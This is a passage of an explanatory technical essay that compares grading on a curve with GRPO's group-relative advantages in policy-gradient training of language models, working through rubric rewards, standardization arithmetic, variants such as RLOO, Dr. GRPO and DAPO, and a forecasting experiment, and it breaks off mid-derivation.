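# Norm-referenced grading and group-relative advantages in policy-gradient training

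## Relative scores, absolute scores and the ceiling of a rubric

Norm-referenced grading scores a piece of work by how it compares with other pieces of work. The best-known form is grading on a curve, in which a teacher ranks the class and gives, say, the top fifth an A, whatever marks those pupils earned. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and similar methods use a related procedure to train language models. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes several answers to one prompt, and these answers form a *group*. A second model, the *judge*, scores them, and each answer counts as good or bad according to how its score compares with the others. One can picture the policy as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

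Norm-referenced grading and group-relative advantages both work poorly when nearly every score is high. If most of a class gets full marks, a curve has to separate the pupils by one or two slips. Similarly, if all the answers in a group satisfy almost every rubric item, the training procedure has few differences between them to learn from.

### Three readings of one mark

Ana, one of 25 pupils in a class, spells 18 of 20 words correctly on a test. *Criterion-referenced* scoring compares her with a stated standard. She can spell 90 percent of the list, regardless of how her classmates scored. *Norm-referenced* scoring compares her with the class. Twenty classmates scored 19 or 20, so she ranks 21st, and a curve that gives the bottom fifth the lowest grade would give it to her. *Ipsative* scoring compares her with her own earlier results. She spelled 12 words correctly on a similar test last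 month, so she has gained six.

All three readings use the same paper. W. James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, writes that the basic difference between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced testing is how educators interpret the results (reproduced in New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test*). The comparison group can be one other than the pupil's own class, and publishers of standardized tests usually use a norm group that took the same test earlier.

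Retrospectives such as *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) trace the criterion-referenced idea to psychologist Robert Glaser's 1963 article in *American Psychologist*. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, found the term "criterion-referenced test" in a 1962 book chapter by Glaser and David Klaus. Reference works also credit Glaser with "norm-referenced". He pictured a continuum of knowledge from no proficiency to perfect performance, and a score was meant to describe what a person at a given point can do, without reference to anyone else. Many educators later took the "criterion" to be a pass mark. Glass attributes that shift largely to Popham, who combined Glaser's term with another writer's talk of minimum acceptable performance. Of the two senses, Glaser's fits the scoring of language models, where a score usually runs from zero to full marks with no pass line.

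The two kinds of test also differ in whether scores need to vary. Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that variability is irrelevant to a criterion-referenced test. If all 25 pupils spell all 20 words correctly, the teacher has learned that the class knows the list, which was the purpose of the test. The same result would be a failure for a norm-referenced test because it doesn't rank the pupils.

The word "ipsative" is older than either of Glaser's terms. According to *Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022), Raymond Cattell coined it in 1944 for measurements that have meaning only relative to one person. Abdi's example is a pair of people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one counts all three as favorites and the other finds all three dreadful. The rankings don't show this difference. Educators use the word a little differently. Martínez-Arboleda uses it to mean judging a student's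 performance against that student's own previous performance. The concept has some bearing on GRPO, since every answer in a group comes from the same policy. GRPO can also lose the kind of information missing from Abdi's rankings, because sixteen excellent answers and sixteen poor ones can produce the same set of relative scores.

### The rubric reward

A rubric, in this setting, is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. The reward format discussed here comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI. The team had a language model write the criteria, about seven or eight per prompt on average, usually with a reference answer in view. A judge then checks each criterion against the policy's answer and records 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided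 by the weight of all the criteria:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *k* the number of criteria, *w<sub>j</sub>* the weight of criterion *j* and *c<sub>j</sub>* the judge's score of 1 or 0 for that criterion. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. The result is a criterion-referenced score, which depends on the answer and the criteria but not on other answers.

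One of the medical prompts concerns a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. His base deficit, a measure of that excess, is 40 milliequivalents per liter (the prompt writes it as −40). How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents, then recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid full correction carries risks of its own. The rubric has seven criteria, which carry these weights under the scheme that the team used for training:

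| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation, then the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
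| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the optional one earns 5.0/5.3, or 0.94. Another answer applies the formula correctly and interprets the base deficit, but then recommends the whole 780 at once. It fails on the dose, the explanation, the adjusted dose in the steps and the warning, so it earns 2.0/5.3, or 0.38.

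A "pitfall" is a common or dangerous error. For training, the team phrased pitfall criteria positively, so that avoiding the error adds to the score. The printed rubric uses different weights, ranging from 2 to 5, with −1 for the pitfall. With these weights, the formula would give a faultless answer 22/21, slightly more than full marks.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it return a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In both versions they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on groups of 16 answers. The single rating gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it gave a relative gain of up to 31 percent over a judge that rated answers without a rubric. The weighted sum was easier to interpret but more brittle.

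These experiments are good evidence that rubrics can train a weak model, but they provide much less evidence about training a strong one. In the team's comparisons on a thousand held-out HealthBench prompts, no trained policy scored above 39 percent, so all of them were still far from the maximum, at least on the physicians' criteria.

### From a score to a training step

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each token. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. A policy-gradient method samples some answers, attaches a number to each, and adjusts the model's parameters so that some of the answers become more probable and others less. That number is the *advantage*. Its sign sets the direction of the change and its size sets the strength. In symbols, the change in the parameters is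 proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where *G* is the number of answers in the group, *A<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage of answer *y<sub>i</sub>*, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x*) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to that answer. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the answer's log-probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

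Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, each with probability 0.50, and has one adjustable preference number for each. One sample of each answer earns rewards of 1.0 and 0.4. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.7 (*centering*) leaves advantages of +0.3 and −0.3, and one step with a step size of 1 raises the probability of the better answer from 0.50 to about 0.65. If the rewards are 1.0 and 0.94 instead, the advantages are +0.03 and −0.03, and the same step raises the probability only to about 0.515. If both rewards are 1.0, both advantages are zero and the step leaves the probabilities unchanged.

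*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual training objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. When all the advantages are zero, only the penalty still affects training, and it does nothing to improve the answers.

Group-relative training takes criterion-referenced scores as input but needs them to vary within each group. If every response gets full marks, which Popham and Husek would have accepted as a perfectly good test result, the update has no direction in which to improve. When the differences are small but not zero, GRPO counteracts the shrinkage by dividing the centered scores by the group's standard deviation. This restores the differences to full size whether or not they deserve that much weight.

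### What near-full marks can hide

The *ceiling* is the region near a rubric's maximum score, where most answers satisfy almost every criterion. Where it lies depends on the criteria as much as on the answers. Glass made this point about school tests using two Stanford Reading Test items written for the same narrow objective, telling the spelling "ir" from similar spellings. Among second-graders in the norm population, 56 percent picked out "firm" correctly and 88 percent picked out "girl". In a New Jersey assessment, seventh-graders averaged 86 percent on addition problems set out vertically and 46 percent on those set out horizontally. A high score may therefore reflect easy items, and a group average of 0.97 on a rubric does not by itself show that the answers are nearly as good as they can be.

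If 16 answers to the bicarbonate question all score 1.0 or close to it, there are at least three possible explanations.

**The answers are equally good.** All 16 give the same dose, reasoning and warning, and differ only in wording, so training has no better answer to favor. Any difference in their scores is an error by the judge, and an update based on it pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction or in the direction of the judge's bias.

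**The rubric lacks a criterion.** Some answers also advise measuring the blood gases again before giving more bicarbonate, while others stop at the first dose. A physician might well prefer the fuller advice. None of the seven criteria mentions follow-up measurement, so a judge that applies the rubric faithfully gives both kinds of answer the same score, even if it marks the existing criteria more finely.

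**The scale is too coarse.** The rubric has a criterion on explaining why the first correction is partial. One answer says that a full dose would be unsafe, while another explains what can go wrong and how a partial dose reduces the danger. Both pass and get the same 0.7. With the weights in the table, the highest reward below 1.0 is 0.94, so a difference in quality does not affect the reward unless it changes the verdict on a whole criterion. The 1-to-10 rating has a similar limit, because most strong answers can only get a 9 or a 10.

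Shan and Shao describe binary checklists as easy to aggregate but coarse, and see a middle ground in descriptors that define several levels of performance for each criterion. They also observe that criteria typically define what to evaluate but not how. This makes the boundary between a missing criterion and a coarse scale less sharp than the examples suggest. "Describes the complications of overcorrection" could be an eighth criterion or the top level of an existing one. The distinction is still useful because a judge asked to apply the rubric more finely can work from the wording of a coarse criterion but has nothing to work from if the criterion is missing. One group can also include both ten interchangeable answers and six that differ in ways the rubric does not list.

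Suppose 15 of the 16 answers score 1.0 and one scores 0.94. That answer may have failed to interpret the base deficit, or it may have phrased the interpretation in an unusual way that the judge missed. We can't tell which from the scores alone, and relative scoring puts that answer last in either case.

Developers can respond in several ways, which use different information. Rescaling the scores, by standardizing them or converting them to ranks, uses only the scores the judge has already given, so it cannot separate two answers with the same score. Asking the judge to compare two or more answers side by side collects new judgments, which may capture differences that a checklist misses but may also reflect the judge's biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Adding criteria changes the standard itself, and the score can remain absolute.

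When absolute scores bunch at the top, does scoring answers against each other keep training informative, or does it enlarge the judge's errors?

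## How GRPO turns a group's scores into advantages

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The dominant method for this kind of training was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the *value model*, alongside the policy. The value model predicts how much reward an answer will earn. PPO then compares the actual reward with this prediction, the *baseline*, so an answer gets credit only for doing better than expected.

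The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it must predict the score at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. Shao and colleagues removed it. They had the policy answer each question 64 times and used the average score of those answers as the baseline. They also thought this suited reward models, which typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

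Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of training, as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer it applies to. For any such number *b*,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. A good baseline does make the individual steps less erratic. Without one, eight answers scoring between 0.9 and 1.0 would all get a strong push upward, and the small differences between them would be hard to detect.

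### The procedure

For one prompt, a GRPO step works like this:

1. The current policy writes *G* answers.
2. The judge gives each answer a score, *r<sub>i</sub>*.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
5. It assigns the resulting number to every token of the answer.

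Steps 3 and 4 give the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* is the group's mean score and σ is its standard deviation.

Step 5 is crude. If failing one criterion out of ten gives an answer a negative advantage, the passages that satisfy the other nine get that same negative advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer version, in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardized scores from that point on. Rubric rewards are usually given for whole answers, so the simple version applies to them.

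The original objective also averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a 500-word answer counts about twice as much as a token in a 1,000-word answer with the same advantage. Two other parts of the objective limit how far the policy moves but don't affect how scores become advantages. One is the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The other, *clipping*, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, commonly 20 percent, while the policy learns from one batch of answers.

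### Seven full marks and one near miss

Suppose a judge scores eight answers on a rubric with ten criteria of equal weight. Seven answers satisfy everything and score 1.0. The eighth misses one criterion and scores 0.9. The mean is 0.9875, so the seven answers lie 0.0125 above it and the eighth lies 0.0875 below. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\times 0.0125^2+0.0875^2}{8}}\approx 0.03307$$

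Dividing by it gives the low answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38.

If the eighth answer instead fails all ten criteria and scores 0.0, the mean falls to 0.875 and the distances from it become 0.125 and 0.875, ten times what they were. The standard deviation is also ten times larger, at 0.3307. The advantages are therefore still −2.65 and +0.38, so the eighth answer gets the same advantage whether it fails one criterion or all ten. With a gap of *d* between the low score and the others, the low answer lies 7*d*/8 below the mean and the standard deviation is √7 *d*/8, so *d* cancels and the low answer's advantage is always −√7.

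The only low answer in a group of *G* gets an advantage of −√(*G*−1), so the penalty grows with the size of the group. It is −3.87 in a group of 16 and −7.94 in a group of 64. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, standardization keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1 whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 1.

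Standardization keeps the relative spacing of scores when there are three or more different values. If six answers score 1.0, one scores 0.9 and one scores 0.0, their advantages are +0.42, +0.11 and −2.63. The 0.9 answer, which got −2.65 before, now gets a small positive advantage because a much worse answer has pulled the mean below it. Standardization does remove the overall scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first covers a much larger range of quality, but both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

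These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared distances by *G*. Some software divides by *G*−1 instead. The GRPO code in verl, an open-source training library, calls a standard function that does this by default, so the seven-and-one group would get −2.47 and +0.35. The gap cancels whether the divisor is *G* or *G*−1.

### Equal and nearly equal scores

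When all eight answers get the same score, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Training code avoids this by adding a small constant, ε, to the denominator, so every advantage is zero, as it is with centering alone.

The constant ε is normally far too small to soften the result when scores are nearly equal. In verl its default is 0.000001. The standard deviation in the seven-and-one group is about 33,000 times larger, so ε changes the advantages by roughly 0.003 percent. It would halve them only if the low answer scored about three millionths less than the others. A reward model that outputs long decimals could produce such a gap, but on a ten-item checklist the smallest nonzero gap is 0.1. A large ε would make the size of the gap matter again. With ε set to 0.1, the low answer would get −0.66 if it scored 0.9 and −2.03 if it scored 0.0.

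No advantage can exceed √(*G*−1) in size, even when the scores in a group are similar and the standard deviation approaches zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *REINFORCE++* that the advantage explodes in this case, but only the multiplier does, rising from about 3 when the low answer scores 0.0 to about 30 when it scores 0.9. The advantage is bounded because, if one answer lies a distance *a* from the mean, the deviations of the other *G*−1 answers must sum to *a* in the opposite direction, which makes the standard deviation at least *a*/√(*G*−1). A single low answer reaches this limit if all the other scores are equal. The danger when scores are near the maximum is that a tiny difference gets the largest advantage the formula allows.

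Groups with exactly one answer below full marks are common when a policy is good. If each answer independently has a 95 percent chance of full marks, about 66 percent of groups of eight have identical scores and another 28 percent have exactly one answer below full marks. That 28 percent makes up about five in six of the groups the policy can learn from.

### Other ways to treat the spread

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, sort the best-known variants by what they do with the group's standard deviation, σ. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero. Their main theorem, the *group-standard-deviation identity*, concerns answers that are simply right or wrong. If *k* of the *G* answers are right, the GRPO update for that prompt is

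$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here *s̄*<sub>+</sub> is the average gradient of log-probability over the right answers, and *s̄*<sub>−</sub> is the average over the wrong ones. The update moves the policy along the difference between them, which favors right answers over wrong ones, and σ scales the step. The step is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong.

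The proof covers only rewards of 0 and 1, and only the first update after the answers are sampled. A line of algebra extends it to rubric scores with two different values. The GRPO update still has the coefficient √(*k*(*G*−*k*))/*G*, which is 0.33 for the seven-and-one group however far apart the two scores are. The standard deviation, however, depends on that gap, and is only 0.033 when seven answers score 1 and the other scores 0.9. With partial credit, the standard deviation therefore no longer equals the size of the update, and a group whose scores barely differ can move the policy as far as one whose scores are 0 and 1.

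**RLOO**, or REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, is older than GRPO. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models and credits it to a 2019 paper by Wouter Kool and colleagues. RLOO compares each answer's score with the mean score of the *other* answers. In the example, the low answer gets 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. For each of the others, the remaining scores are six 1.0s and one 0.9, so it gets about +0.014. Leaving out an answer's own score keeps the baseline independent of that answer, as the argument about baselines requires. The group mean is not fully independent because it includes that score, but Bay and Yearick show that the effect is trivial. Subtracting the group mean always gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (*G*−1)/*G*, and a small change in the learning rate makes up for this factor.

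In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert describes RLOO and GRPO as similar methods that differ mainly in clipping and in how they apply the drift penalty. This seems to understate the difference for groups with scores near the maximum, where dividing by the standard deviation makes the low answer's advantage 26 times larger in GRPO than in RLOO.

**Dr. GRPO**, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The low answer gets −0.0875 and the others +0.0125. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, where the scores vary least. They also removed the averaging over answer length. In their experiments on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much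 shorter, which mostly supports the change to the length term. The comparison removed both divisions at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

DAPO (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's formula but changes which groups enter the batch. Its *dynamic sampling* discards every prompt that the policy always or never answered correctly, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. A batch full of such unanimous groups would produce a weak, noisy update. Adding dynamic sampling to a system that already had DAPO's other changes raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

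The published rule counts correct answers, so rubric scores require a slightly different test. The version in NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo* documentation selects prompts whose scores have a nonzero standard deviation. The group with seven equal scores and one lower score passes this test, and its advantages remain +0.38 and −2.65. Dynamic sampling therefore replaces exactly tied groups with groups that may be nearly tied.

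Discarding unanimous groups also takes extra computation. Bay and Yearick estimated the share of unanimous groups from the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 215,608 mathematics problems. The share is 44 percent with eight answers per group and still 17 percent with 64. If each answer has a 95 percent chance of full marks, a developer would have to sample about three groups of eight for each one kept. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this filtering also biases training toward problems of middling difficulty, because very easy and very hard prompts rarely pass. It proposes varying the number of answers sampled for each prompt instead.

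**Batch-wide scaling** subtracts the group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of scores across all the prompts in a training batch. Hu and colleagues use this in the version of REINFORCE++ that samples several answers per prompt. A group's advantages then depend on the other groups in the batch. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.20, the low answer gets −0.44 and the others +0.06. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also gives a formula that takes the mean from the whole batch. In a batch with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30, that would give the low answer +1.0 and the others +1.33, so even the worst answer to this easy prompt would become more probable.

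Some developers use a fixed multiplier instead. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* centers the scores and multiplies them by 6. The table shows each method's results for the same eight answers, first with the low answer at 0.9 and then at 0.0. It holds the batch-wide standard deviation at 0.20 in both cases.

| Method | Low answer at 0.9 | The other seven | Low answer at 0.0 | The other seven |
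|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.65 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| DAPO (keeps the group) | −2.65 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| RLOO | −0.10 | +0.014 | −1.00 | +0.14 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.0875 | +0.0125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| Batch-wide scaling | −0.44 | +0.06 | −4.38 | +0.63 |
| Centering, then × 6 | −0.53 | +0.08 | −5.25 | +0.75 |

The comparison along each row matters more than the absolute numbers, because a factor that is the same for every group works like a change in the learning rate. Under GRPO and DAPO, an answer that misses one criterion has the same effect as one that misses all ten, whereas under the other methods it has a tenth of the effect.

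Batch-wide scaling offers this protection only while other prompts in the batch produce larger differences. Suppose that a third of the groups have seven scores of 1.0 and one of 0.9, and the rest have eight scores of 1.0. The batch-wide standard deviation is 0.019, and each 0.9 answer gets an advantage of −4.58, a larger penalty than GRPO would give it. Once a policy scores near the maximum on the whole training set, dividing by the batch's spread enlarges small gaps just as dividing by the group's does.

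### Does the division help?

Experiments on dividing by the standard deviation have given mixed results. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times under each of three schemes. On the harder part of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, average final accuracy was 87.1 percent with each prompt's own standard deviation, 85.3 percent with a global one and 84.2 percent with plain REINFORCE, which has no such scaling. The order was the same on two other problem sets. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation generally hurt final performance on Countdown, a number puzzle. The company Mistral compared group scaling, minibatch scaling and no scaling for *Magistral* (2025) and saw no significant difference. Hu and colleagues report an average of 24.1 percent for batch-wide scaling on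 competition math with Python tools, against 22.6 percent for GRPO, but their method also uses a different form of the drift penalty.

These tasks mostly have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. With only two possible scores, a gap of 0.1 never occurs, so the experiments provide little evidence about rubrics on which answers differ by one small item. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* is more relevant because its rewards take many values between the extremes. Training with a fixed multiplier of 6 instead of the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. However, the multiplier changes the size of the steps as well as their relative weights, and a higher training reward need not mean better answers. The result is still consistent with the arithmetic. A multiplier of 6 matches GRPO's division when a group's standard deviation is about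 0.17, and it gives groups with less spread smaller updates than GRPO would.

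## Where GRPO resembles grading on a curve and where it differs

A teacher who uses a strict curve gives out the same number of As however well the class does. The grades always add up to the same total, so one pupil can move up only if another moves down. GRPO's advantages share this property, since they add up to zero in every group.

Teachers use curves partly because exams differ in difficulty, and comparing pupils who sat the same exam removes that difference. GRPO does the same for prompts by subtracting the group mean, so an answer isn't penalized because its prompt was hard. Both practices also hide general progress, so developers have to track the raw scores to see whether the policy is improving.

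Grading on a curve and GRPO differ in what is maximized. A pupil graded on a curve wants a better grade and can get one only by outranking classmates. In GRPO, an advantage is only one part of a training step, and the step can serve an objective that can't be identified from any single advantage. Finding that objective requires working out the average step.

### The goal of centered scores

Let *J* be the policy's expected score on a prompt, meaning the average it would earn over endlessly many answers. Write *s*(*y*) for the gradient of the log-probability of answer *y*. Then

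$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,s(y)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the answers the policy might write. *J* is an absolute quantity, because each answer earns its rubric score whatever the other answers earn. The centered advantage splits into the answer's own score and the scores of the others:

$$A_i=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

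Now multiply by *s*(*y<sub>i</sub>*) and average over all the groups the policy might write. The first term gives (1 − 1/*G*) times the gradient of *J*. The second gives zero, because the policy writes the other answers independently of *y<sub>i</sub>*, and a baseline that doesn't depend on an answer contributes nothing on average. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,s(y_i)\Big]=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\nabla_\theta J$$

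*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model that reports probabilities of future events, and the same proof works for rubric scores. The factor is 7/8 for groups of eight. It is the same for every prompt, so it changes only the step size.

Groups of two are small enough to check by hand. Suppose a policy gives an answer worth 1.0 with probability 0.9 and an answer worth 0.9 with probability 0.1, and a single number, the log-odds of the better answer, controls the choice. The expected score is 0.99, and it rises by 0.009 per unit of log-odds. In 82 percent of pairs, both answers are the same and both advantages are zero. In the other 18 percent, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, and together they contribute 0.025 to the update. The average update is 0.18 × 0.025 = 0.0045, which is half of 0.009 and matches the factor 1 − 1/2.

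Centering the scores makes the advantages add up to zero, but training still moves the policy toward the criterion, because the policy can shift probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones. Similarly, if a teacher could replace some of the weaker pupils with copies of the stronger ones, the average mark would rise even though the curved grades would still add up to the same total.

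The derivation requires each score to depend only on its own answer. A judge that reads all eight answers together, and marks the rest more harshly after an excellent one, violates this condition. The equation holds only on average over many steps, and only for the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect. *J* is the expected score, not the expected quality, so centering does not correct any flaws in the rubric.

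### The goal of standardized scores

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximizes. The effect is easiest to see when answers simply pass or fail. If a policy passes a prompt with probability *p*, its expected score is *p*. In a large group the mean is close to *p* and the standard deviation is close to √(*p*(1−*p*)), so the average update is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

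Centering alone would give ∇*p*. The extra weight is 2 when *p* is 0.5, about 3.3 when *p* is 0.9 and about 10 when *p* is 0.99. It is symmetric around 0.5, so a prompt that the policy passes only 1% of the time also gets a weight of about 10.

This weight, 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)), is the derivative of 2 arcsin √*p*. In large groups, standardized training therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √*p* over the prompts, whereas centered training does so on the average of *p*. The arcsine curve is steep at both ends, so raising the pass rate on one prompt from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the standardized objective about four times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 on another. The objective would still rise if the first prompt made that gain while the second fell from 0.50 to 0.47.

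Failures are rare near a pass rate of 1, so ∇*p* itself shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*(1−*p*), and a weight of 10 does not make the step ten times as large. Other things being equal, the centered update at *p* = 0.99 is about a twenty-fifth of its size at *p* = 0.5, and the standardized update is about a fifth. With standardization, the update still shrinks as *p* approaches 1, but more slowly.

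Real groups are not large, and this weakens the effect further. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mainly about giving policies hints on hard problems, derive the exact weight for a group of any size. They divide by the sample standard deviation, the version with *G* − 1. For sixteen answers they report weights of 3.16 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 1.87 at a pass rate of 0.5. Their formula also gives the other values in this table:

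| Pass rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 2.31 | 3.16 | 4.30 | 4.59 |
| 0.99 | 2.44 | 3.61 | 6.68 | 10.05 |

When a prompt has a pass rate of 0.99, all eight answers pass in 92 percent of groups of eight, and those groups contribute nothing. At that group size, the prompt therefore gets only about 1.4 times the weight of one that the policy passes half the time, while in very large groups it gets five times the weight. A developer who increases the group size to estimate the mean better also increases the relative weight of prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1.

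On any single pass/fail prompt, the standardized update still points, on average, toward a higher pass rate. The distortion appears when training adds up the updates from many prompts. Kim and Barke point out that if two prompts pull the parameters in different directions and get different weights, the combined update points in a different direction from the gradient of the average score.

With rubric scores, which take many values, the outcome depends more on group size. In a group of two, standardization keeps only the sign of the score difference and discards its size, so an answer's average advantage is its chance of beating another answer from the same policy minus its chance of losing. GRPO is therefore most like a contest when it uses pairs, even though the judge scores each answer separately.

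### A forecaster trained with and without the division

Ye and colleagues tested the division in an experiment where the exact size of each score matters. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searches a news archive that stops at the date of the forecast, then reports a probability for each possible outcome. Its reward in the main runs is the negative of the *Brier score*, which sums the squared differences between the reported probabilities and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the rest). The Brier score ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

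The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. For an event with a true chance of 80 percent, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.32. Exaggerating to 94 percent worsens the average to 0.36.

Centering preserves this incentive, but standardization can destroy it. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and all the forecasts in a group are close to 80 percent. Raising a forecast slightly improves its score a little if the event happens and lowers the score four times as much if it doesn't. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so these effects cancel on average and the forecasts stay at 80 percent. But all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so the standard deviation of their scores is also four times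 as large when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the downward push in those groups only as strong as the upward push in the others. Because the upward push occurs more often, the forecasts drift upward.

The team's formula for the new target divides each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In this example, the target rises from 80 to about 94 percent, and once the forecasts reach 94 percent, it rises again to about 98. With more than two outcomes, this division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, so overconfidence isn't inevitable. The proof assumes very large groups of forecasts based on the same evidence, but in training each group had only sixteen forecasts, each based on its own search.

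The experiment compared training runs that differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. The team evaluated the models on 230 later events, with 3,188 forecasts per model. Training on the Brier score gave a final Brier score of 0.763 with this division and 0.673 without it. Training on a logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, gave Brier scores of 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

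The gap between the Brier-trained models overstates the effect of standardization on forecasting. About half of it comes from invalid outputs, which received the worst possible score of 2. The standardized model produced 121 of these, and the other model produced 3. The log-trained models produced only 10 and 13, so nearly all of their gap comes from the probabilities they gave. With standardization, log training left the model worse at forecasting than it was before training, and slightly worse than uniform guessing.

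The models in each pair did not differ significantly in how often their most probable outcome was right. Standardization made the probabilities too extreme but left the ranking of outcomes largely intact. The statistical tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

The experiment shows that the spread of a group's scores can carry information, and that a policy trained without that information can learn the wrong thing. It does not show that standardization harms rubric training, because luck affects rubric scores much less than it affects forecast scores.

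### When the group becomes a real contest

The derivation for centered scores breaks down if an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group. Some developers choose such rewards deliberately. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat its favorite answer, so they add a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* gives a general formula for what happens next. Its main analysis uses centered advantages without the division. The average update is proportional to

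$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,s(y)\big],\qquad \alpha=-\frac{1}{G-1}$$

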